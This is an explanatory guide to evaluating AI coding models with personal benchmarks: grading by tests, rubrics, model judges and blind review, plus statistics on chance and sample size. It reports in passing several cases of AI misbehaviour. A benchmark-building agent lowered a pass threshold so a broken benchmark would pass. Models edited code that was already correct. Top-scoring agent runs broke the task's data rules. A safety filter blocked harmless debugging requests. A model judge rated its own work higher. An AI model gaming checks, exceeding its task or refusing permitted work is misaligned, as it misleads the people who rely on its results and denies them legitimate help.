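Whether tests or maintainers grade the work can affect which model looks better. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models. It also estimated how long a task each model could complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. GPT-5 was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4 when graded by tests (39 minutes to 35), but behind when graded by maintainers (2 minutes to 4). METR warns that these estimates are unstable, so they don't establish which model was better, but they are a reason for an engineer to read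 the code before switching models based on test results.

Each model in the study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and try again, so the study doesn't show that the models were unable to write acceptable code. velimattiv's login ticket, which went through rounds of review, is closer to ordinary work. All five models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the rejection rate may be quite different for current ones.

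METR found little sign of the opposite error, in which tests reject good work. The maintainers reviewed some changes that had failed the tests on 27 tasks, and found good work on only one of those tasks. But METR didn't pick those changes at random, and people had already screened SWE-bench Verified for tests that were too strict. Tests copied straight from an engineer's old commits haven't been screened this way.

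Tests that check too little are easy to miss. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers named such tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the AI agents did so in 4.1%. An engineer who asks a model to check their tests should therefore read the tests too.

Some bad behavior passes even a thorough set of tests. In a second experiment, Mehta fixed the bug before the model started but still gave it the original bug report. The right response was to notice that the bug was already fixed and leave the code alone. All four models edited the already correct code in 60% to 90% of their runs. Such an edit will pass the hidden tests if it breaks nothing. An engineer can turn any old bug into a task like this by supplying the fixed code and checking whether the model changes it.

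### Written rubrics

A rubric for a plan, a code review or an explanation has to be specific. Microsoft's *Building AX evals that actually work* (2026) cites "The code should use proper error handling" as a bad criterion, because two reviewers would score it differently. The guide's better version describes which errors the code should catch, which it should retry and what it should pass back to the caller.

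The guide recommends splitting a rubric into small checks and writing down what passes, what fails and when to skip the check. For the photo developer's plan to share a library between two computers, one check might look like this:

- **Interrupted copies.** Pass: the plan explains how the program avoids leaving a damaged file, for example by copying under a temporary name first. Fail: the plan never mentions interruptions, or mentions them without a remedy. Skip: the plan keeps all photos in one place, so nothing needs copying.

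The grader needs the option to skip a check because a model may solve the problem in a way the developer didn't expect. Without that option, the grader has to pass or fail something that isn't in the plan. But a check that the grader skips for most plans gives the developer very little information.

A rubric also reflects its author's opinions about good work. Shahidi and colleagues used one at Meta that deducted points for changes the task didn't call for. At a higher effort level, models scored better overall but wrote larger changes and lost points on that check. The researchers think the penalty is fair if the extra work was unwarranted, but not if it was useful. Engineers have to decide whether such work is useful in their own projects, and should do so before seeing the results, since the decision could determine which model wins.

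The rubric must stay out of the model's instructions. Microsoft has seen people put both in the same prompt, which turns the task into a test of whether the model can follow the rubric. Scores from before and after a rubric change aren't comparable, so the engineer should save every model's work and regrade it whenever the rubric changes. Shahidi and colleagues hadn't saved the code their models wrote, so they had to run the models again to try different graders.

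### Model judges

A model judge can apply a rubric to hundreds of answers in the time it would take a person to read a few. It works best with narrow questions. Microsoft asked a small model to check whether projects used recent versions of a library. The judge could find the version number but couldn't reliably tell whether it was the latest, however the team worded the question, so they used an ordinary program for that comparison. They also stopped having the judge add up scores, because the totals looked plausible but were wrong. Each problem had given the team a week of bad data.

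Mistakes about the technology itself are harder to notice. A model that doesn't know how a library works may write incorrect code, and a judge with the same gap will approve it. The risk is greater for private projects, because no model learned their conventions in training. The rubric therefore has to describe correct use, and someone who knows the project has to write or check it.

Microsoft suggests testing a judge on five to ten pieces of real model output that a person has already graded. If the judge disagrees with the person, the wording is usually ambiguous and needs tightening. The engineer should also have the judge grade the same work several times to see whether the verdict changes. In one set of Meta's benchmarks, Shahidi and colleagues found that up to one verdict in six flipped between identical runs of the judge.

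A judge's idea of the user can matter even more. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026), model judges compared answers to short programming problems from the point of view of different users. They chose GPT-5.1 over the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B 91% of the time when judging for an advanced programmer, but only 3% of the time when judging the same problems for a beginner. When the researchers also rewrote the problems to suit the beginner, that 3% rose to 77%. The judges were models playing users, so real beginners might disagree. Still, an engineer who tells a judge to "grade this as a senior developer" may be unknowingly deciding which model wins.

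### What went wrong on the Ed-o-meter

Grading errors can easily reach a published ranking. *The Ed-o-meter* (Yau, 2026), a one-person benchmark that covers more than programming, compared 17 models on 28 practical tasks in August 2026, with one attempt per model at each task. Automatic checkers decide whether an answer passes, and a model judge separately scores its quality out of ten.

One task is to write a vegetarian recipe. The checker searches the answer for forbidden ingredients, and it failed good vegetarian recipes from three models because they contained phrases such as "uses no fish sauce". Yau overruled the checker and counted them as passes. With 28 tasks, one such mistake changes a model's score by about 3.6 percentage points. Eight models tied at 96%, one task behind the leader, so a single wrong mark could have decided which model came first.

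The benchmark also marked Claude Opus 5 down twice for pointing out an attack that it had resisted. Yau reports that checker errors "flip the safety ranking". A few errors are enough to do this because the published security scores appear to be based on only about six tasks, so each wrong mark would move a model's score by about 17 points.

Opus 5 scored 43% on coding, where a safety filter run by the provider blocked four harmless debugging tasks before the model produced anything. That score fits three passes out of seven, so Opus 5 may well have passed every coding task that reached it. Yau calls the filter a "measurement hazard" and the score does mislead people who take it as a measure of how well Opus 5 can debug. For somebody choosing a model, however, a blocked request is still a failure because the bug remains unfixed. Recording blocked runs separately from wrong answers would show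 both how well the model debugs and how often its provider blocks requests.

The quality marks are also a problem because Claude Fable 5 graded its own answers. It gave them an average of 9.3, compared with 8.6 to 8.7 for the other models it judged in the same run. The gap may reflect favoritism or better answers. Yau labels the 9.3 as self-judged and says it needs an independent judge. It also covers only 11 of the 28 tasks. Any favoritism did not stop Fable 5 from later giving Kimi K3 a higher mark, 9.5.

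A judge from another company would be a useful check. When Shahidi and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges, both ranked the competing systems in the same order, but Opus gave scores about 11.5 points higher. An engineer can switch judges and still get a sensible ranking, as long as the new judge regrades all the models. If GPT grades one model and Claude grades another, the difference in scores may be due to the judges rather than the work.

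### The owner's own judgment

A project's owner knows things that no other grader does, such as which code is about to be replaced and what will annoy them in six months. Many people already rely on their own judgment to test models. Itzhak and colleagues surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical, and 82% had tested models informally on their own prompts. Correctness was the most common criterion, at 92%, followed by clarity at 59% and fit with the user's way of working at 41%.

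Knowing which model wrote what can bias the owner's grading, even when they are sincerely trying to be fair. They may dismiss a bug as a slip if they trust the model, but treat the same bug from an unfamiliar model as proof that it can't code. They may also read work more closely when they expect it to be bad, and so find more wrong with it.

Seeing another grader's opinion can also sway a grader. When experts at Meta checked the model judge's verdicts, they could see the models' names and the judge's reasoning. Shahidi and colleagues acknowledge that this could have made the experts more likely to agree with the judge. OpenAI had its engineers form their own view of each task before they saw the automated analysis. An owner who uses a model judge should likewise grade the work before seeing the judge's verdict.

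Claire Vo, who hosts the podcast *How I AI*, tested five models on product plans, app prototypes, wireframes, coding and conversational style, and published the results on 30 June 2026 in *Building a Custom Benchmark for Sonnet 5*. She tried to keep model names out of the grading by reviewing about 64 outputs labeled only by letter. She scored them from one to five, mainly on whether she would ship them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, two of the five models being compared, also graded the work.

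The model judges put Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3 Pro joint first. Vo's own ranking was almost the reverse, with the older Sonnet 4.6 at the top and Gemini last. When she combined the scores, giving hers 70% of the weight, Sonnet 5 fell to fourth.

Both sides were partly right. The judges caught broken features and unmet requirements that Vo had missed while working quickly. She was harsher about cluttered designs, unclear writing and a tone she disliked. Her taste is a good basis for deciding which model she should use, since she has to work with the results, but it is much weaker evidence of what Sonnet 5 can do. The judges preferred Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 on the coding tasks, so the combined ranking would have misled an engineer who only wanted help with code.

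Vo repeated the test a month later with seven models and a single judge, GPT-5.5. *My Surprising Verdict on Claude Opus 5* (Vo, 2026) lists both sets of scores and the combined index. The last column below recalculates that index from the two scores, using her stated weights of 70% and 30%.

| Model | Vo | Judge | Published index | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 77 | 88 | 78 | 80 |
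| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52 | 89 | 77 | 63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70 | 90 | 76 | 76 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 55 | 85 | 69 | 64 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 55 | 81 | 66 | 63 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 71 | 49 | 49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32 | 66 | 48 | 42 |

The stated weights put Sonnet 5 fourth, but the published index puts it second. Opus 5 comes first in both. Vo doesn't explain the difference, though she did say she trusted Sonnet 5's position least. The index may combine scores task by task, with some tasks graded only by the judge. When a model builds the scoring page, working out at least one total by hand can catch this kind of discrepancy.

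Vo's opinion also counted for more than its weight, because her scores range over 45 points and the judge's over only 24. After weighting, her scores can separate two models by up to 31.5 points and the judge's by about 7, so hers mostly determine the ranking.

### Grading blind without a colleague

Someone working alone can use Vo's method, because a script can hide the models' names. ChatPRD's *How to Conduct a Blind 'Vibe Check' to Evaluate AI Model Quality* describes the basic steps. The following version adapts them for code and adds some checks on the reviewer.

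1. Before running any models, write down the question you will answer, such as "Would I merge this?", and describe work that would earn a 1, a 3 and a 5.
2. Have a script run the models and save each result in a folder with a random name. It should store the list of names in a file that you don't open, remove signatures and chat logs, and format all the code the same way.
3. Add the original human fix as if it were another model's work. Set aside a copy of one or two results under new names to grade on another day.
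4. Grade one task at a time, in an order the script has shuffled. Give each result a score and a one-sentence reason, and guess which model wrote it.
5. Save the scores, then open the list of names. Don't change any scores afterwards.

The additions show how far to trust the grades. If you reject your own fix, as METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the merged human changes, your standard may be stricter than the one you apply at work. If the copies get very different scores, small gaps between models mean little. If you guess which of five models did the work and are right much more often than one time in five, you can recognize the models' styles, and your expectations may be affecting the grades again.

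Blind grading also hides things that matter to the owner. Vo found Opus 5 timid, wordy and tiresome to work with, but none of that showed in the finished prototypes. She decided to give it design work it could do unattended and to keep GPT-5.6 Sol for coding that involved a lot of back-and-forth. The owner should consider cost, speed and the experience of working with a model when choosing one, but should record them separately and look at them after grading the work.

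### Checking the grader with models of known strength

Benchmark Factory, the Meta system that builds tasks from old commits, can check a whole benchmark without anyone grading each answer. It runs several models whose relative strength people think they already know. If their scores don't fall in the expected order, something may be wrong with the tasks or the grader.

For most of their benchmarks, Shahidi and colleagues put Claude Opus 4.7 at the top, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 together in the middle, and Opus 4.5 at the bottom. Each model's pass rate had to be at least five percentage points higher than that of any model in a lower group. Every pass rate also had to fall between 10% and 85%, so that the tasks were neither too hard nor too easy to show a difference. GPT-5.5 usually graded the solutions, comparing each with the original change and scoring it out of 100.

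The researchers then broke the grader in five ways to test whether the check would detect the faults. They used 52 tasks and replaced Opus 4.7 with the newer Opus 4.8.

| Grader | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working grader | 73% | 65% | 71% | 64% | Right order, but some gaps too small |
| Compares the work with the wrong task's answer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Rejected |
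| Reads only the model's account of its work | 96% | 94% | 96% | 90% | Rejected, scores too high |
| Doesn't see the original change | 100% | 98% | 100% | 90% | Rejected, scores too high |
| Scores by length alone | 65% | 54% | 58% | 54% | Rejected, wrong order |
| Passes anything scoring 10 out of 100 | 100% | 98% | 98% | 98% | Rejected, scores too high |

The check rejected all five broken graders, but under the original rules it would also have rejected the working one. With so few tasks, two of the gaps between models were about two points instead of five. The researchers had expected problems with small samples and had set a looser rule in advance, based partly on average scores. Under that rule, the working grader passed and the broken ones still failed.

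Two of the broken graders, one that read only the model's account of its work and one that never saw the original change, still ranked the models correctly by average score. A grader can therefore rank models correctly without looking at the code. Both were rejected only because they passed nearly everything. With a pass mark of 94 out of 100, the one that read only the model's account would have been accepted.

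The team also estimated how often a benchmark could pass by luck. They treated results from Opus 4.7 at four effort settings as if they came from four different models, then shuffled the labels within each task so that no real order remained. In 20,000 simulations for each benchmark, the shuffled results passed at most 0.22% of the time on one attempt and at most 1.4% within five attempts. Luck alone therefore rarely produces the expected order, but the simulation did not include Benchmark Factory's repairs, which are the likelier source of a false order.

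Opus 4.5 scored 0% on an early benchmark because someone had entered an invalid model name. The AI agent building the benchmark took the score as a sign of low ability and tried to repair the benchmark by lowering the pass mark from 80 to 60. The system then accepted the benchmark, and the researchers had to retract it. They now check each model's turns, tool calls and tokens to confirm that it ran before they read its score.

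This check can reject an accurate benchmark, because the expected order of the models may be wrong. A newer or more expensive model can be worse at a particular kind of work, and a good benchmark would show that.

Shahidi and colleagues recognize this danger. They group closely matched models together, judge overall pass rates instead of individual tasks, and remove a task only if it has a defect. When several graders found Sonnet 4.6 at least as good as Opus 4.6, they changed the expected order and kept the benchmark. But they rejected another benchmark after the supposedly weakest model repeatedly scored above one from the middle group. The replacement drew on more projects and used a newer set of models, so nobody found out whether the surprising result was correct.

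The researchers describe passing the check as necessary but not sufficient for a valid benchmark. The expected order remains an assumption. The check can't detect a fault that lowers every model's score equally, such as a vague task description. All their evidence comes from one company.

Requiring the stronger model to win may be too strict for a personal benchmark, whose owner wants to find out which model is better on one project. Under a rule that Opus must beat Sonnet, Fullscript would have thrown out its first comparison, in which Sonnet finished one task ahead, even though that result helped the team choose a model. Running the check with two models that are far apart in capability, such as a current one and one from two years ago, is safer. If the old model wins, the owner should read its answers before changing any tasks.

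Besides an empty patch, an engineer can give the grader other work of known quality. Shahidi and colleagues submitted original changes from three of their benchmarks, and the grader passed all of them. It rejected every submission that contained only a comment, solved a different task or consisted of padding. When they submitted only the first half of the files in each change, between 8% and 28% passed, depending on the benchmark. Some of those half-finished changes may have been good enough, so an engineer who tries this should read each one that passes.

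## How much of a difference is chance

Suppose the photo developer gives two models the same 20 tasks and has a grader that never makes a mistake. One model passes 14 and the other 12. The gap could still be luck, which can come from two places.

Chance affects the gap between two models' scores in two ways. *Run noise* comes from the model, which picks each word partly at random, so an early choice can lead it to a different file and a different fix. *Task noise* comes from the developer's choice of tasks. The project's history could have supplied hundreds of others, and a different set of 20 might have suited the other model better.

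Repeating a benchmark reduces only the error from random variation between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of 32 web applications, tested the Claude and GPT models three times each. The grades of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 varied by about 0.025 between runs, far more than the 0.001 difference between the two models. More runs might eventually show which model is better on those 32 applications, but not which would be better on another 32.

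Results can vary a lot between identical runs. *WatchPoint* (2026) tested a coding model alone and with a simulated user who steps in only after a failed first attempt. The first attempts were therefore made under the same conditions in both tests, but on 113 of the 980 tasks (11.5%), the first attempt passed in one test and failed in the other.

Most of those flips cancel out over 980 tasks, but they may not over 20. With a second model, the pass rate on one project of about 20 tasks fell from 60% to 25%, although nothing relevant had changed. That was the worst of 41 projects, so most owners would see smaller swings. But someone who has run their own project only once can't tell whether its score is prone to large swings.

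Both models ran at *temperature* zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. Even at zero, where the output should in theory always be the same, it varies, partly because of tiny rounding differences in the computers that run the model. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes a test of twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature, each run ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each combination's best and worst scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart, and temperature zero didn't make the scores steadier. It also made one model much worse. In the same harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero. An engineer who lowers the temperature to get steadier scores may therefore be testing the model at a setting people don't use.

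A small benchmark is noisier, because noise shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. In that experiment, a typical run landed about 1.5 points from the model's average. On 36 similar tasks, a typical run would be off by about 5.6 points, or two tasks. The experiment used open models from 2025, and current models may be steadier.

### Error bars for a pass rate

The usual way to express this uncertainty is the *standard error*, which is roughly how far a score typically falls from the true value. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* tasks, the formula is:

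`SE = sqrt(p(1 − p) / n)`

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that the formula assumes the tasks are a random sample from a much larger pool. The "true value" is the pass rate the model would get on the whole pool. If each task is run once, the formula covers both run noise and task noise.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 22 of 36 tasks in Fullscript's first comparison, so *p* is 0.61 and the standard error is 0.08, or 8 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of 45% to 77%. If someone repeated the comparison many times with new tasks, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true pass rate.

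With few tasks, fewer of them do. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the method on simulated benchmarks where they knew the right answer. Even with 100 tasks, the supposed 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The formula also gives a perfect score a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail. They recommend the *Wilson interval* instead, with *z* = 1.96 for 95%:

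`(p + z²/2n ± z·sqrt(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)`

For 22 of 36, the 95% Wilson interval is 45% to 75%. The free Python library SciPy calculates this with `binomtest(22, 36).proportion_ci(method="wilson")`.

Both formulas assume one result per task. An engineer who runs 36 tasks three times each has 108 results but only 36 tasks, and entering 108 as *n* makes the interval too narrow. Miller's solution is to average the runs for each task first and then measure how much the 36 averages vary.

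### Why 36 tasks may count for fewer

Suppose five of the photo developer's tasks depend on how the program names files. A model will probably pass or fail all five together, depending on whether it understands the naming rule, so the five tasks provide little more information than one of them would.

Miller measured this effect on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. The ordinary standard error was 0.44 points. Allowing for the grouping raised it to 1.34. The corrected formula is:

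`SE_grouped = sqrt(SE² + (1/n²) · Σ(sᵢ − p)(sⱼ − p))`

Each *s* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The sum covers every pair of different tasks within a group, counted in both orders. When tasks in a group tend to pass or fail together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows.

Results within some of Fullscript's eight task families seem to be correlated. In the first comparison, Haiku 4.5 solved every recommendation-logic task but none of the four on data formats. A rule of thumb from survey research estimates how much information this loses. If each group has *m* tasks and the correlation within groups is *r*, then *n* tasks give about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With eight equal groups and a correlation of 0.2, which is a guess, Fullscript's 36 tasks would be equivalent to about 21 independent ones, and Sonnet's interval would widen to about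 40% to 79%.

Eight groups are too few to measure the correlation well. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, even the corrected formula gave intervals that were too narrow when there was little data. An engineer can reasonably treat the width of the Wilson interval as a minimum for the uncertainty.

All 36 tasks also come from the same codebase. This is fine when Fullscript is choosing a model for that codebase, because the team is partly testing how well models handle its conventions and oddities. But for a claim about general capability, the team has a sample of one codebase, and it is impossible to estimate from one codebase how much codebases differ.

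### Fullscript's two rankings

Fullscript ran its tasks once per model with the usual add-on "skills" (packs of extra instructions and tools). It later ran them again with the skills disabled, for a fair comparison with models that couldn't load them. The intervals below are Wilson intervals calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Solved, skills on | 95% interval | Solved, skills off | 95% interval |
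|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 22 of 36 | 45–75% | 24 of 36 | 50–80% |
| Opus 4.8 | 21 of 36 | 42–73% | 26 of 36 | 56–84% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 16 of 36 | 30–60% | 14 of 36 | 25–55% |

Opus gained five tasks and overtook Sonnet. The skills may have been hurting its performance, or it may have been lucky the second time. Both the skills and the luck changed between runs, so these results can't separate their effects. Fullscript acknowledges that noise from single runs is larger than the gaps between the models. The team could have learned more by running the original setup twice. If Opus had improved as much with nothing changed, chance alone could have explained the gain.

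Another of the team's experiments suggests the opposite. The team tried two skill packs, separately and together, on all three models. Seven of the nine combinations beat the same model with only its built-in skills, one tied and one did worse. Opus, for example, solved 15 of the 23 coding tasks with only the built-in skills and 17 with a pack called superpowers.

The packs' apparent benefit could be due to chance. Each model had only one run without a pack, and its three other results are all compared with that run, so one unlucky run would make every pack look useful for that model. No combination of model and pack gained more than two tasks, which noise between runs could easily produce. The skills may well help, but Fullscript's advice to use superpowers for safety-rule work on the larger models is based on gains of two tasks out of eight.

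The evidence is much stronger that Haiku does worse than the other two models on this codebase. It completed at least five fewer tasks than either of them in the first comparison and at least ten fewer in the second. Its intervals overlap with theirs, but that doesn't prove the models are equal.

Bowyer and colleagues suggest a more direct calculation. It starts by treating every pass rate as equally likely, uses the results to work out which rates are still plausible, and then estimates the chance that one model's true rate is higher than the other's. By this method, Sonnet has a 92% chance of being better than Haiku in the first comparison, but only a 59% chance of being better than Opus. In the second, Opus has a 69% chance of being better than Sonnet.

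A 59% chance is hardly evidence that Sonnet is more capable, though it was enough to justify making the cheaper model the default.

### Comparing results task by task

Those calculations don't use the fact that the models did the same tasks. A task that both models pass or both fail doesn't help decide which is better, so a *paired test* looks only at the tasks where their results differ.

In Fullscript's harness comparison, for example, Sonnet 4.6 solved 18 of 36 tasks in Claude Code and 22 in pi, a minimal harness with four tools. The verdict was the same on 30 tasks. Since Sonnet solved four more tasks in pi, it must have solved five of the remaining six only in pi and one only in Claude Code.

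If the harnesses were equally good, each of those six tasks would be like a coin toss. Six tosses have 64 possible outcomes, and 14 of them are at least as lopsided as five to one in either direction. The *p-value* is 14/64, or about 0.22. This is an exact McNemar test, and `binomtest(5, 6).pvalue` computes the p-value in Python.

Two equally good harnesses would produce a split this uneven about 22% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 22% chance that they are equal. Most researchers want a p-value below 0.05 before they claim a difference, and Fullscript's is well above that, at about 0.22.

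Six disagreements may not be unusual even between two runs of a single harness. At the flip rates in *WatchPoint*, running 36 tasks twice with nothing changed would produce four or five. Fullscript recommends pi to people who care most about solving the most tasks, but the data barely support that. Its figures on cost and speed are more convincing. Pi cost $22.66 against $35.28 and used 43% fewer input tokens, but took about 65% longer per task.

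The standard error of the gap would have been 11.6 points if the two scores had come from different sets of tasks. Pairing the scores by task cuts it to 6.6 points without extra runs. To use pairing, an engineer has to save each model's result on every task, because totals don't show where the models differed.

The number of disagreements also limits what a paired test can find.

| Tasks where the models differ | Least lopsided split with p below 0.05 |
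|---|---|
| 5 | None, since 5–0 gives 0.06 |
| 6 | 6–0 |
| 10 | 9–1 |
| 15 | 12–3 |
| 20 | 15–5 |

An engineer can estimate in advance how many tasks they would need. Miller gives a formula for this. With one run per task, the usual 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, it simplifies to:

`n = 7.85 × (q − d²) / d²`

Here *d* is the gap between the models' pass rates, and *q* is the share of tasks that one model passes and the other fails. The 7.85 comes from the 5% significance level and 80% power. If one model's true pass rate is 10 points higher and the two differ on 30% of tasks, *n* is 7.85 × 0.29 / 0.01, or about 230 tasks. With the same 30%, a 20-point gap would take about 50 tasks and a 5-point gap about 930.

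With 36 tasks and the same rate of disagreement, the gap would have to be about 23 points, or eight tasks. Fullscript's benchmark can therefore detect a much better or much worse model, but it will usually miss the smaller differences between leading models, so finding no difference is weak evidence that there isn't one.

### Dan Luu's repeated runs

Most engineers stop after one or two runs, so they never see how much their results would vary. Luu did up to 50 runs per condition. Luu's coworkers had been recommending "caveman mode", instructions that make a model write in clipped phrases to save money. In one of the test tasks, GPT-5.5 had to make some code run faster. A speed of 1.0 means no change, and higher is better.

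| Runs | Speed, caveman | Speed, standard | Cost, caveman | Cost, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.027 | 0.987 | $12.10 | $23.10 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | $12.45 | $40.38 |
| 50 | 1.03 | 1.01 | $17.97 | $24.21 |

The figures are averages of the runs so far. Someone who stopped after one run would have reported faster code at about half the price. After two runs, the speed advantage was gone but the saving had grown to 69%, which happens to be close to the figure given in caveman mode's documentation. After 50 runs, the saving was 26%.

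On the first task, the chance that caveman mode gave better results was 96%. Luu then tried other tasks, and the chance was 17% on a second optimization task and 4% on a task to write a program that plays a board game. Another 50 runs of the first task would not have shown that the result varied this much between tasks. Luu tried more models and effort settings, found no consistent pattern, and decided that caveman mode wasn't worth using.

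The models' scores overlapped heavily too. On the first task, GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" effort setting had a standard deviation of 0.075 between runs. Luu averaged the runs for each combination of GPT model, effort setting and caveman mode. The averages ranged from 0.986 for the worst combination to 1.055 for the best, a gap of 0.069. If every combination varied as much as GPT-5.5 did, a single run of the worst would beat a single run of the best about 26% of the time.

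The averages vary much less than single runs. With 50 runs, the standard error would be about 0.011, so a gap of 0.069 is probably real. But it is too small to show up reliably in one run, and someone who used both models for a week might not notice it.

Speed tasks have an extra source of noise because a computer doesn't always run the same code at the same speed. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026), Chen, Sun and colleagues reran the official solutions to three speed benchmarks on four types of machine. In one benchmark, only 11 of 140 solutions met the benchmark's own standard for an improvement every time, mostly because the improvements were tiny to begin with. Luu reran the slowest results on a machine with little else running, and they were still slow.

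*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) tested AI agents on a single task, improving a program that predicts late flights, and ran six combinations of harness and model 52 times each. A typical combination's results varied more from run to run than the six averages differed from one another. When two harnesses were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead between 28% and 44% of the time. Reliably telling them apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

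### What one surprising failure shows

In June 2026, someone submitted a post by the developer Ali Khallad to the forum Hacker News with the title "Claude Fable 5 missed a bug that Sonnet 4.6 caught". Fable 5 was Anthropic's new top model, and Sonnet 4.6 was older and cheaper.

Khallad's *I Tested Claude Fable 5 Against Private Benchmarks It Has Never Seen* describes four carefully graded tasks built from real bugs. The hidden tests drive a real browser and accept any fix that works. Fable 5 had one attempt at each task and passed three. It failed the hardest, which was to fix two separate visual glitches that appear on a planning board when a user drags a card to another column.

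Khallad's results table lists Sonnet 4.6 as failing that task too. The title may still be right, because the task gives no partial credit and Sonnet could have fixed only one of the two glitches. Another of the four tasks would have supported the opposite title, since Fable 5 fixed a bug that GPT-5.5 had failed to fix.

One failure is weak evidence of how often a model fails. A model that fixes a certain bug 80% of the time will fail to fix it one time in five. When two models do many tasks, the weaker one will also often pass a task that the better one fails. Suppose the better model passes each of 20 tasks 80% of the time, and the weaker one 50% of the time. On any one task, there is a 10% chance that the weaker model passes and the better one fails. Over all 20, there is an 88% chance that this happens at least once. With thousands of engineers testing every new model, some will get striking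 results by chance, and they are more likely to post those than unsurprising ones.

Repeated failures on the same task are much stronger evidence than a single failure. The web framework project Ruby on Rails (2026) runs each task in its benchmark three times. Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a task worded like a report from a security test. A model with an 80% chance of passing each attempt would fail all three less than 1% of the time. The project suspects Fable 5 mistook the task for a security problem. Its successor, Fable 5.1, fixed everything in the same report.

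Fable 5.1 completed around 95% of the tasks in preliminary runs but did worse in the official one, and the project reported that the model "got unlucky". That is plausible, but the preliminary runs could equally have been lucky. If nothing else changed, the best estimate is the average of all the runs. Engineers who rerun a test only when a favorite model does badly, and keep the better result, will inflate that model's score. A fair rerun includes the other models and counts every attempt.

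It is worth reading the logs before rerunning a test, because a low score may come from faulty test software rather than chance. In *Same Agent, Different Score*, abahgat had small models play the text adventure game Zork five times each. In one round, the average score of Google's Gemma 4 26B fell from 13 to 5. The logs showed that the test software had stopped two of the five games because it wrongly classified the model as stuck while it was collecting everything in the kitchen. After a fix, the average rose to 19. More runs with the faulty software would have made the average more precise but would not have corrected the error.

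Surprisingly good results need the same treatment. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared 312 flight-prediction runs. Ten of them broke the task's rules about data, including the seven with the highest scores.

Sometimes the owner needs to see only one failure. If a model deletes a customer's data during a test, the owner knows this can happen and may not care whether it happens one time in five or one in fifty. But the failure doesn't show that another model is safer, especially if that model has been tested only once.

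### More tasks or more runs

An engineer who can run each of two models 60 times could give each model 60 tasks once, ten tasks six times, or something in between. The table shows the standard error of the gap between the models' scores, using assumptions from one of Miller's examples. These assume that the chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the tasks, and that the models moderately agree on which tasks are hard.

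| Tasks | Runs of each task per model | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 8.6 points |
| 30 | 2 | 9.6 points |
| 20 | 3 | 10.5 points |
| 10 | 6 | 12.9 points |

Adding a new task is always better than repeating an old one, because a new task reduces both task noise and run noise, while a repeat reduces only run noise. The difference can be modest, though. *Claude Fable 5* (3h4x, 2026) reports a personal benchmark that ran Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 three times on each of ten tasks. Under the same assumptions, its standard error would be 14.9 points, compared with 12.2 for 30 tasks run once each.

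The table also leaves out the cost of making a task, which includes finding a suitable commit, writing the brief and checking the tests. If making a task costs as much as six runs, the best choice under these assumptions is three runs per model, the same number 3h4x used. But the engineer only has to make a task once and can use it on every new model for years, which is a reason to make more tasks.

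An engineer who has only 20 usable tasks should spend the rest of the budget on repeat runs of those tasks. Running each task three times instead of once would cut the standard error from 14.9 points to 10.5. Further runs would help less, and no number of them would bring it below 7.5.

Repeated runs also show how consistent a model is, which matters when deciding how to use it. In the Zork games, Gemma scored 25, 25, 0, 40 and 5, while Mistral Small had a lower average but never scored below 5. abahgat would choose Mistral for a single attempt, and Gemma if there were time for several attempts and a way to keep the best. The gap between one attempt and several can be large on coding tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt in one harness. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time.

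The engineer doesn't have to repeat every task the same number of times. Luu found that on DeepSWE, a public benchmark that runs each task four times, the best models passed most tasks either every time or never. The engineer learns almost nothing from repeating such tasks. To save runs, the engineer can run every task once with each model, then rerun only the tasks on which the two models differed, several times for both. Only the new runs should count, because the engineer chose those tasks for their differing first results. This method will miss tasks on which the models got the same result by luck.

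Fullscript's team could run the six disputed tasks five more times in each harness. That would take 60 runs, fewer than the 72 needed to repeat the full comparison once. If pi kept winning the same five tasks, the team could read the logs to see what it did differently. If the two harnesses did about equally well, the original five-to-one split was probably luck. Even a clear win for pi would cover only six tasks, so the team would need new tasks to find out whether pi solves more of the team's work in general.

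## What is left to learn when every model passes

In November 2025, Simon Willison had early access to Claude Opus 4.5 for a weekend and used it for real work on sqlite-utils, a tool for handling SQLite databases. In two days, Opus did most of a large reorganization of the code, in 20 commits that changed 39 files. The preview expired on Sunday evening with a few issues still open. Willison writes in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (2025) that he switched back to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace.

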